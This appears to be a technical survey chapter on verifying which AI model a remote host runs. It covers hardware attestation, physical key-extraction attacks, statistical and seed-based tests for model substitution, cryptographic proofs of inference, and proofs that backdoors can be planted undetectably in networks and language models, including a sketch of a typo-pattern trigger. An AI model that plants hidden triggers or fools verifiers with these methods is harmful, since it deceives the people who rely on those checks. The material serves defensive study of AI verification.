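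A verifier can chain these together. The library could learn that the model answering visitors is the one that got a certain score on a certain test, and that it was fine-tuned from a known model on a known dataset, without the developer having to reveal the data or repeat the run. This gives the hash some of the meaning that the Trusted Computing Group asks for, but every weakness of the test remains, including any failure to trigger a backdoor.

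Training data posed a problem, because training programs read records from an ordinary disk in random order, and the host could alter the data between reads. An ordinary hash of the records would also come out differently for each order. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash every record $d_i$ together with its position $i$ as the program reads it, and multiply the results in a finite field. For one pass through the data, this gives

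$$\text{MSH}(D) = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i).$$

Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the records can be read in random order. Swapping two records still changes the product, because each would carry the wrong position. The reported overhead is less than 11% for common operations, but it is higher for light jobs on large datasets. For example, computing statistics over one collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332 when the data stayed on disk. When the data fitted in protected memory, the measuring added about four seconds.

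Agents from different organizations may also want to check each other. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) compare an agent's model, its tool and a hash of its system prompt with approved versions just before the agent runs. In a simulation, they tested 14 kinds of attack on agents built with five models and had a panel of language models judge whether each attack had been stopped.

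Without the comparison, every attempt to swap in a different model succeeded, because the substitute, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did the work it was given and nothing in its behaviour revealed the swap. The comparison stopped every swap. It also raised the share of altered system prompts that were stopped from 27% to 100%, and the share of altered tools from 81% to 100%. ATI's blocking checks barely helped against prompt injection, though. The agents resisted 52% of attempts with all the checks on and 51% with none.

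These perfect scores depend on measurements being reported accurately. In the simulation, the check ran in the same process as the agents, without hardware support. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI can't detect false reports from a compromised host. ATI would still help against an intruder who got hold of only the library's system prompt.

| System | What the evidence covers | What vouches for it | What it leaves out |
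|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The guardrail and its wrapper, the message and the answer | Amazon's Nitro Enclaves | The model and the private agent |
| Omega | The platform, agent, model, adapters, input and result | AMD and NVIDIA hardware | Changes to a part after its measurement |
| PAL\*M | An operation on a model or dataset, with its inputs and outputs | Intel and NVIDIA hardware | Tools and stored notes |
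| ATI | The model, tool and system prompt | Software on the agent's own host | False reports from that host |

### What protection costs on current hardware

Proof-of-Guardrail's overhead came from encryption and network proxies around the agent's software, so we can infer little from it about the overhead of running a large model on protected GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured that overhead directly in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* by running the same workloads with and without protection on one server with eight B200 GPUs.

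| Workload | Throughput lost to protection |
|---|---|
| Answering questions, well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| Answering questions, software as shipped | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The slowdown comes almost entirely from communication. The GPU calculates as fast as before, but each instruction from the main processor has to go through an encrypted channel, which raised the time per instruction from about 3.5 microseconds to 15.7. Producing a single word can take a couple of hundred instructions. In a synthetic test, sending them one at a time made each step take 2.4 times as long under protection, but recording them once and replaying them as a bundle cut the slowdown to 4%. The slowdown in training is harder to fix because the GPUs constantly exchange data with one another and have to encrypt all of it.

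Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in low overhead figures, but they also report the configurations that performed badly and say that NVIDIA found similar overhead. They didn't measure how long it takes to attest or to start the virtual machine. Attestation probably adds little once a model is running, since *EnclaveX* (2026) found that running its attestation layer slowed inference no more than the confidential virtual machine alone did. So for a host that sets up its software carefully, speed is no longer much of a reason to refuse.

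### After the software has loaded

A measurement describes the software when it loaded. If an intruder exploits a bug to take over the harness at noon, a report signed at one o'clock can still contain the correct measurement from when the harness loaded at nine that morning. The signature would be genuine and the nonce fresh, but a fresh nonce shows that the processor signed the report recently, not that it measured the software again.

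Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that attestation tends to cover only a few components, which a clever adversary can exploit to mislead the relying party. They argue for layers of evidence.

Spina and colleagues' framework takes this approach and repeats the checks while the machine runs. The first layer covers the hardware and firmware, the second covers the loaded software, including the model's signature and the system prompt, and the third covers behaviour. For the third layer, software inside the TEE hashes critical tables in the operating system's kernel, lists the loaded modules, and compares new processes and network connections with lists of permitted ones. It does this every 60 seconds by default, and a machine that sends nothing for two intervals counts as failed. A failed machine loses its keys, and Spina and colleagues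 recommend replacing it with a fresh deployment instead of repairing it.

Regular checks still leave gaps, though much shorter ones than nightly hashing of the weights does. With one check a minute, the chance of catching an alteration that lasts 20 seconds is about one in three. The framework partly addresses this by letting an authorized party demand an extra check at any time.

The behavioural layer monitors processes and connections, not what the agent writes. It would raise an alarm if the library agent suddenly contacted an unknown server. But if a malicious catalogue record leads the agent to tell visitors that their cards have expired, the kernel is unchanged, no new process starts, and the only connection is to the catalogue, so every report would pass. Spina and colleagues put prompt injection outside the scope of infrastructure attestation, and they offer only a place to plug in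 other tools that monitor changes in a model's outputs. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a different kind of evidence, attesting whether an agent's actions fit its authorized job.

MITRE (2026) released the framework in July as a draft for public comment, with two companies and the University of Kansas as partners. For now it only specifies what such a system should do, so a host that cites it would still have to show that it has built one.

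### When the attacker can touch the machine

The designs above assume that nobody can extract the chip's signing key. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that someone with physical access to the server can. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted and up to date. Their equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. With a stolen key, they could sign a report for any software without running it in a TEE.

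Chuang and colleagues used the same attack to pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running their workloads without protection, and to present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They also extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on recent AMD hardware.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel replied that the research doesn't change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD said the same and planned no mitigations, according to The Hacker News (2025), which added that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack in the wild. This position is partly reasonable, because the chip makers design these products for data centres, where they expect the operator to provide physical security. But many customers use TEEs precisely so that they don't have to trust the operator.

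There doesn't seem to be a fix for existing chips. Intel told the researchers that it can't update the memory encryption of current processors with microcode, the low-level code it normally patches, and the researchers expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Some users have responded by asking for proof, in addition to the report, that the chip is in a secure cloud facility, or by accepting only particular processors whose location they know.

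The stricter measure of accepting only known processors makes sense because a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel chip relies on the physical security of every machine that has one. Someone who stole a key from a server in a garage could use it to sign a forged report about the library's agent.

A host can also try to learn secrets without opening the machine's case. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) describes research in which a malicious cloud host infers data from confidential virtual machines by observing cache behaviour and timing. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance for software inside the TEE. Such a leak threatens the privacy of a visitor's questions more directly than the reliability of the attestation report.

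For the library, the value of attestation depends heavily on who has physical access to the server. If the hosting company rents machines from a large cloud provider, its staff can't easily attach anything to them, so a valid report is strong evidence even if the host might be dishonest. The library still has to trust the cloud provider. If the host keeps the server in its own back office, it has the physical access needed to tamper with the machine, and a valid report is much weaker evidence.

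Attestation moves the credential from the agent to the hardware. The library agent still has no password, but the processor it runs on holds a private key, and the verifier accepts a signature from that key as proof, much as a website accepts a password. The everyday meaning of "compromised" applies again here, because the chip's key can leak. The library can't tell from the report whether it has, because a signature forged with the leaked key is mathematically as valid as a real one.

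## Checking a remote model from its answers

Some hosts offer no attestation, but the library can still test what the agent writes. Suppose the contract names an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and the library suspects that the host has switched to a cheaper model. Researchers call such a switch model substitution. The library's chance of detecting it depends on whether the host provides only the text or also the random numbers behind each word choice, some of the model's internal values, or a mathematical proof.

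### With nothing but text

The obvious ways to check which model a remote host is running work badly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several on open models, mostly using compressed copies as the cheaper substitutes. When asked to identify themselves, the models gave at most a family name and a developer. They answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. A classifier trained on writing style distinguished compressed copies from originals no better than chance, though the same approach had been about 98% accurate between different models. Compression barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. A dishonest host can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

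Comparing answers word for word also failed. With randomness switched off, a model always picks its highest-scoring word, so two copies should give identical answers. But across 100 questions, the providers' answers never exactly matched those Cai and colleagues generated on their own machines.

Statistical tests compare batches of answers instead. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed one called Model Equality Testing. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and asks whether the two piles of answers could have come from one source. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If $k(x,x')$ is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token, the version that Cai and colleagues ran computes

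$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k],$$

where the terms average over pairs of answers from the service ($P$), pairs from the trusted copy ($Q$), and mixed pairs. If both sources are the same model, mixed pairs agree as often as the others do and the result is zero. If the trusted copy always answers "yes" and the service says "yes" half the time and "no" otherwise, the result is $0.5 + 1 - 2(0.5) = 0.5$. Real samples almost never give exactly zero, so the auditor shuffles the answers between the piles many times to see how large a value chance alone produces.

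Cai and colleagues tested this on 25 prompts, with answers of up to 50 tokens. For smaller models, the test caught 8-bit compression in fewer than a fifth of simulated audits. It did better on larger models, but only when the host used the compressed copy for most requests. When the host used it for 20% of requests, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same rate at which the test flags an honest host.

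The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the service, but about 100 from a local copy of the model. The auditor scores all of them by how highly the local copy ranks their tokens, then finds where the service's answer falls among the local ones. If the service runs the same model, every position is equally likely, so over many prompts the positions should spread evenly. The prompts can be ordinary questions, which makes the audit harder for a host to recognize. However, Karvonen and colleagues report that the test's developers couldn't reliably distinguish 8-bit models from uncompressed ones.

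Honest hosts don't all run a model the same way. They choose different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the word choice is), discourage repetition to different degrees, and add their own system prompts, often without saying so. A test that treats one configuration as correct may therefore accuse an honest host. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed the audit in *API-TAIL* around this problem. They reasoned that a host's settings shift all its answers together, whereas substituting another model for some requests leaves a few answers that look odd individually.

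Their audit gives each answer a score for how surprising the advertised model finds it. If $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ the surprise the model would expect there on average, and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance, the score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

The auditor finds the temperature that brings the batch's total score closest to zero, which corrects for most of the effect of the host's settings. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than honest configurations normally produce, the host fails.

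One audit takes 200 requests, costs less than 16 cents in fees and needs two to eight minutes on a GPU. On 26 ordinary honest services, the false positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. To measure detection, Mei and colleagues mixed real answers from other models into answers from the advertised one. The table shows some results when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Length of answers | Detected at 5% substitution | At 10% | At 25% |
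|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Previous Qwen release, from another provider | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Previous Qwen release, from another provider | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous Qwen release, from the developer's platform | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Mei and colleagues also adapted the two older tests to the same range of honest settings. With short answers and 10% substitution, neither test detected anything. The researchers work for a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and made the adaptations themselves, but the result is plausible because a test that tolerates every honest configuration has to ignore many small differences.

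The last row shows a serious gap. It involves the same substitute model as the two rows above it, served by its own developer, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. Even with the 33% detection rate in the second row, a pass is weak evidence that the host is honest. At a false positive rate of 3.5%, the highest in that setting, an honest host passes 96.5% of the time and a cheating one 67%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. A library that put the chance of substitution at 10% before the audit should lower it to about 7% after a pass.

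These audits also work better on bare models than on agents. A service that added its own system prompt failed 79% of the short-answer audits and 99% of the long-answer ones, though nobody had accused it of substituting anything. The library's agent always has a system prompt. The library could include that prompt when scoring the answers because it wrote it, but the visitor can't because they have never seen it.

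### With a shared random seed

Text-only tests are weak mainly because a model can answer the same question in many legitimate ways. Karvonen and colleagues remove most of that variation with a method called Token-DiFR. It relies on the fact that software generates random numbers from a starting number, the seed, so anyone who has the seed can generate the same numbers again.

At each step, a model gives every possible token a score. In the most common sampling method, the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The check works like this:

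1. The library and the host agree on the weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and a seed.
2. The host answers a question as usual and returns the text.
3. The library runs the question and the finished answer through its own copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position.
4. The library regenerates the noise from the seed, adds it to the scores and finds the token that should have won at each position.
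5. It measures how far the host's token falls short of that winner, averages this gap over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold set on honest runs.

If $t^*$ is the token in the host's answer, $\hat t$ the verifier's preferred token, $\ell$ the scores, $g$ the noise and $T$ the temperature, the gap is

$$\delta = \big(\ell[\hat t] + T g[\hat t]\big) - \big(\ell[t^*] + T g[t^*]\big).$$

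Suppose only two tokens are possible and the temperature is 1. The first token has a score of 2.0 and noise of 0.1, and the second has a score of 1.5 and noise of 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the host should return the second token. The gap is $2.4 - 2.1 = 0.3$ if the host returns the first token instead, and zero if it returns the second. A single gap of 0.3 might come from rounding or from a different model, so the library has to average the gaps over many tokens. If the agreed settings rule out the host's token, the gap is infinite, and in practice the verifier caps it.

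In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. When a token didn't match, there were usually only two or three candidates for it. This makes it very hard for a host to hide that it has substituted another model. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, which is perhaps a few help desk answers.

AUC is the area under the curve that plots detections against false positives. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen batch from the altered model scores higher than a randomly chosen honest batch, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Karvonen and colleagues report it for the part of the curve where the test flags at most 1% of honest batches, because an auditor who often makes false accusations isn't much use.

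Subtler changes take more text to detect. When the only change was that the host stored the model's working memory of the conversation at lower precision, the verifier typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With small changes like this, more than 95% of the tokens often still match the reference, so most of the text contains no evidence of the change.

A simpler test skips the seed and checks the average probability the reference model assigns to the host's tokens. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this test by adjusting the compressed model's temperature until the averages matched, which reduced detection nearly to chance. The same adjustment didn't work against Token-DiFR.

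Setting the threshold still requires judging which differences are acceptable. One popular software package, running the correct weights of one model, produced differences about as large as those from the lower-precision memory. Karvonen and colleagues excluded it from their main definition of honest behaviour, but a different customer could reasonably have accepted it.

The main limitation is that the verifier needs the model's weights. The library can check a host that serves an open model, but customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can't check those companies' closed models this way. The companies could run the check on their own servers, where it might catch a fault like Anthropic's serving bugs sooner. The verifier also needs the exact context, which for an agent includes the system prompt, the notes and any search results. The host would have to log these and give the library the log.

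The host also has to reveal its sampling method and let customers set the seed. Without that cooperation, the library can still send questions at temperature zero, where sampling adds no noise, and check that the host always chose the top-scoring token. This check works today and catches honest mistakes. But a dishonest host could run the genuine model only for temperature-zero requests, which ordinary users seldom make.

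### Why honest runs differ

Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with $100 + 0.4$, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$ and then adds 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101.

A model does an enormous number of such additions for every token. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that a GPU groups them differently depending on how many requests it is processing together. The effect on the scores is tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one is chosen. The wording of the library agent's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the host's machines.

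Changing one token changes the context for every later token. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time, then ran them again on a busy server. In most of the cases they examined closely, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but almost none matched after it. Comparing whole answers therefore works poorly. Token-DiFR avoids this problem because the verifier runs the host's text through the model and judges each token given the tokens before it in that text.

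A host can also make its software deterministic, so that the same request always gives the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. To prevent this, the lab wrote GPU routines that add numbers in the same order however many requests arrive together. A verifier that uses the same model, software and type of chip as the host can then require an exact match instead of setting a threshold.

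Making answers deterministic slows the server. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, a server handling 11 requests normally produced 931 tokens per second, but only about 415 when one request needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch then had to use slower routines. Better routines might narrow the difference. Gond and colleagues propose generating text at full speed, then replaying short stretches of it in a fixed order and redoing any that don't match. More than half of the requests needed no redoing, and requests that don't need determinism can skip the replay.

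### Evidence from inside the model

A host could also send some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. These reveal much more per token than the text does, because two models can choose the same word while their activations differ.

One such method is TOPLOC. As *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the host records the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer once every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. A verifier with the weights runs the same text through the model and checks whether its own activations are close enough to the host's.

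Karvonen and colleagues' alternative, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations differently. Both sides use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix $P$, which projects a long list of activations $a$ onto a much shorter one. The host sends $Pa$, the verifier computes $P\hat a$ from its own run, and the score is the distance between them:

$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert_2.$$

Random projections shorten lists of activations while roughly preserving the distances between them, so activations that differ noticeably usually still differ after projection. The projection's seed is unrelated to how the host chooses words, so the host doesn't have to reveal its sampling method. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit compression from two tokens, while Token-DiFR needed up to 300. Activation-DiFR also needed 25–75% less data than existing methods to reach the same accuracy.

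But matching activations show only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it. Suppose the host wants the library agent to tell a visitor that her card has expired. The host can write that message itself, run it through the genuine model and send the resulting activations, which will match those the verifier gets from the same text. The check works better against a host that wants to save money, because producing valid activations requires running the full model, but a host that wants to deceive visitors may accept that expense.

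The verifier's computing needs are less clear. Checking a finished answer takes fewer computing resources than writing one, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work for a company developing such a system, say a check takes about 1% of the resources needed to produce the answer. Karvonen and colleagues say that parallel processing is often only three to five times as fast as generation, which would put the figure considerably higher. Either way, the verifier needs a machine that can run the model, and most libraries don't have one.

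Activation checks must also allow for rounding differences between machines. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that harmful tampering can fit within this tolerance.

### Cryptographic proof

With a cryptographic proof, the library wouldn't need the weights or a machine to run them. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them in the way a hash does. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim to be proved as

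$$y = F(W, x, r),$$

where $W$ is the committed weights, $x$ the prompt, $r$ a seed that the provider didn't choose, and $y$ the answer. The provider attaches a proof that running the model on $x$ really does give $y$. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, whoever checks it learns nothing else about the weights, so a company could prove which secret model had answered.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the kinds of cheating that such proofs could expose. A routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, for example, or an attacker might tamper with the text on its way to the user.

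To build a proof, the provider turns every step of the computation into equations and commits to all the intermediate values. Checking each equation separately would take too long, so the provider combines them into polynomials, which the checker tests at random points. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. Sable picks its points from a set of about $2^{124}$ numbers, so a provider whose equations are false has almost no chance of passing. Solberg puts that chance at $2^{-103}$, under standard assumptions about hash functions.

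Until recently, these proofs were too slow to use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the well-known earlier system zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. Systems from November 2026 are much faster. The figures for FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, come from Solberg, whose system competes with it.

| System | Model | Proving speed on one GPU | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
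|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion weights) | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion weights) | About 111 tokens per second | About 18.8 MB | Yes |

A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. But a host doesn't have to prove every answer. If the library waited until it had the answers and then asked for proof of one in a hundred, and each proof cost 50 times as much as the answer, the host's computing bill would rise by half.

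The two systems also prove somewhat different things. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, along with the random choices and the decision to stop. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard, and it doesn't check the random choices or detect whether someone has cut the reply short. If the library agent wrote "The branch is open on Friday, except on public holidays", a host could stop after "Friday" and still have a valid proof of the shorter answer. Sable's main weakness is that its proofs leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model entirely, so Sable suits open models.

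Both systems also replace the original model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because a proof needs an exactly defined computation. The replacement behaves a little differently. On one collection of text, the top-ranked next token from Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. On standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. The match is probably close enough for a help desk, but the library would have to approve the whole-number version as its reference, and the host would have to serve it.

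*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to avoid this by proving answers from ordinary, unmodified serving software. Producing a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time, so the approach still needs to become faster.

Other researchers have sped up proofs by checking less of the computation. On Llama 2 7B, zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme that commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, and the checker then verifies the proof in 12.44 milliseconds. But the proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB against 183 kB for zkLLM, and it reveals only the activations along a path through the network, so any one check could presumably miss an alteration elsewhere.

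In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the provider similarly commits to its activations, and the checker then challenges it on selected layers. On Llama 2, this adds 0.97% to the provider's time and 0.12% to the checker's. The provider can't change an activation after committing to it, but the assurance that the answer is correct is only statistical and depends on which layers the checker chooses. Baser and colleagues say the commitment checks don't establish where an output came from.

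*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately so that many machines can work at once. Its proofs are small, at about 6.9 kB per layer, but that figure is for layers up to 768 numbers wide, and modern language models use 4,096 or more.

### How many answers to check

Proofs and reruns are both expensive enough that most customers would check only a sample. If a host substitutes a share $\rho$ of its answers and the checker recognizes every substituted answer it examines, the chance that $n$ random checks catch at least one is

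$$1 - (1-\rho)^n.$$

If 5% of answers are substituted, 59 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one, since $0.95^{59}$ is about 0.049. The number of checks needed is roughly $3/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of answers substituted, so the library would need about 3,000 checks if one answer in a thousand were substituted. If the checker recognizes a substituted answer only half the time, the number roughly doubles, to 119 for the 5% case.

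The formula also assumes that the host can't predict which answers the library will check. If the library sends its own test questions, the host may learn to recognize them. It is safer for the library to choose answers from real conversations after the agent has given them. The host would have to commit to its records before the library chooses, so that it couldn't replace a bad answer when asked for it.

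Random sampling works well against a host that cheats to save money, because the host has to substitute many answers to save much, but it can easily miss someone with a particular target, who may need to alter only one. Suppose the agent answers 300 questions a day and an intruder alters the reply to a visitor who asks where to enter her card number. If the library checks 59 of those answers at random, it has about a 20% chance of checking the altered one. If it only sends its own questions about opening hours, it has no chance. To rule out a single altered answer, the library would have to check every conversation, or at least every one in which an altered answer could do real harm.

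Even checking every answer would test only whether the host ran the named model as agreed. The proof or rerun does not test whether the context is trustworthy, so a reply steered by a malicious catalogue record would pass, as it would under attestation. A visitor who receives a proof would also need to know what was in the context besides her question.

A host can pass the check by running exactly the model it promised, even if that model is harmful. For example, if the model already had a backdoor when the developer published it, the library's trusted copy has the same backdoor.

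## What mathematics says about ruling out a backdoor

Signatures, attestation and reruns will all pass if someone planted a backdoor in the library's model before anyone recorded its hash, because the reference copy contains the backdoor too. To rule out a backdoor, someone has to examine the model itself. Whether anyone can do that depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor and what the inspector can see.

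### No program detects every virus

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses. If such a detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself. The program would do nothing if the detector labeled it a virus and infect other programs if the detector labeled it harmless, so the detector would be wrong in both cases.

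Virus scanners can still be useful. Cohen pointed out that any particular virus can be caught by a suitable detector, although someone could then write a virus that evades that detector. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, similarly argues that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice.

Cohen's proof also doesn't transfer directly to a language model. It needs a program that can run the detector on itself, and it allows programs unlimited memory and time. A model with fixed weights does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token and accepts a context of limited length. It therefore has a finite number of possible inputs, and in principle a checker could try them all. With 100,000 possible tokens and only 20 positions to fill, the number of inputs is

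$$100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}.$$

A machine that tried a billion billion inputs per second would need $10^{82}$ seconds to try every 20-token input, and the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. The library agent's context is also much longer than 20 tokens, and someone would have to judge whether each answer was bad.

So the obstacle for a model is the amount of computation needed. Diomidis Spinellis proved a related result for viruses of limited length that rewrite themselves as they spread. A fast detector that never made a mistake about such viruses could also be used to quickly solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Nobody knows a method for satisfiability that is fast in every case. But a detector that raises some false alarms can be fast, and Spinellis thinks most users would accept one.

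That result shows only that some cases are hard. An attacker needs to produce a hard case on demand, and cryptography makes that possible.

### Backdoors that no amount of questioning can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell applicants a way to get approved by changing a few insignificant details in their applications. The bank will test the model before using it, so the company has to build a backdoor that the tests won't detect.

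The proof relies on digital signatures, but this time the attacker holds the private key. The altered model behaves exactly like the honest one unless the input carries a valid signature, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. Suppose the bank had an efficient way to find even one input on which the two models disagree. That input would contain a valid signature, so the bank would have forged one without the key. If $h$ is the honest model and $\tilde h$ the altered one, then

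$$\Pr\big[\text{tester finds an } x \text{ with } \tilde h(x) \ne h(x)\big] \;\le\; \Pr\big[\text{tester forges a signature}\big],$$

and the probability on the right is negligible if the signature method is secure.

The result applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The altered model scores as well on the bank's tests as one without the backdoor, and someone who sees a few doctored applications still can't make a new one. Retraining the model a little may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that anyone can rebuild a network so that it gives the same answers but doesn't change under further training by gradient descent, the standard method.

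Their proof doesn't show that the signature check is hidden from someone who reads the weights. An inspector might notice that part of the network does something odd, but still couldn't find an input that sets it off. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a 2024 paper in which Andis Draguns and colleagues used cryptographic operations to build a backdoor directly into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) says that no efficient search can find an input that triggers this backdoor, even with access to the weights, but that an inspector might still be able to tell that the model has one.

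This nearly settles the matter for the library's visitor, who can only ask questions. If whoever trained the model was competent and malicious, no set of questions she could ask would rule out a backdoor.

### When the inspector can read the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues have a separate result for an inspector who receives the network's design, all its weights and its training data. Here the attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from one trained without tampering.

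This guarantee is stronger but much narrower, covering only two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. For one type, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as much of post-quantum cryptography does. For the other, it assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of many noisy variables.

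The argument works because the distribution of the honest random numbers is known, so "indistinguishable from honest" has a precise meaning. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, note that relying on this known distribution is one of the result's main limits. Nobody can write down the distribution of weights that an honest training run should produce for a large language model. Eggen and colleagues describe backdoors that evaded selected defences in experiments on more realistic networks, but these backdoors have no cryptographic proof.

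Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a further weakness in the lattice version, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the secret can find misleading inputs that work even better than the attacker's, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power. Their own theorem fixes this and extends to networks with many layers. Even inspectors with unlimited computing power could tell a tampered network from an untampered one only slightly better than by guessing.

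The theorem assumes that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that later layers roughly preserve differences between inputs, and that the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. An ordinary language model doesn't meet the first condition, because training adjusts its first layer too. The backdoor also gives its owner less control than the one in the loan example. The owner can take any input and produce a very different one that the network treats as nearly identical, but can't choose the output.

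In small tests on a single layer, the planted pair of inputs gave outputs hundreds of millions of times closer together than the best pair that three search methods could find. (At that strength, the guarantee against unlimited computing power no longer holds.)

An inspector with unlimited computing power could find the pair by trying every input but still couldn't detect the backdoor, because honest networks of this type contain such pairs too. No efficient method finds them. The tampered network is different only because its trainer knows where one is, so "backdoored" here describes what the trainer knows, which no examination of the file can reveal.

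Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could also use the secret pair to prove that they trained the model. They would reveal the pair, and anyone could check it with two queries. This is a better password than the library's "heron" because a thief can't extract it from the weights. But, like "heron", it would probably survive retraining, because it depends on the first layer and an intruder could leave that layer unchanged while retraining the later ones.

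### The extension to language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any neural network, even from an inspector who has all the weights, if honest developers obfuscate their models before releasing them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

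The type they need, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of the same size always behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. The proof compares three models. The first is honest. The second has an extra branch that no input can reach, so it behaves exactly like the first, and the two look alike after obfuscation. The third has the same branch, but a secret input can reach it. It differs from the second only in using a pseudorandom number, generated from a short secret, in place of a truly random one, and no efficient test can tell those apart. If no efficient test can detect either change, none can distinguish the honest model from the one with a working backdoor.

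For a language model, the attacker also needs a method for hiding the secret in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues assume such a method exists and sketch an example in which a pattern of deliberate typos spells out a code. They have a guarantee that someone who has seen the trigger used can't make a new one, but they don't extend it to language models.

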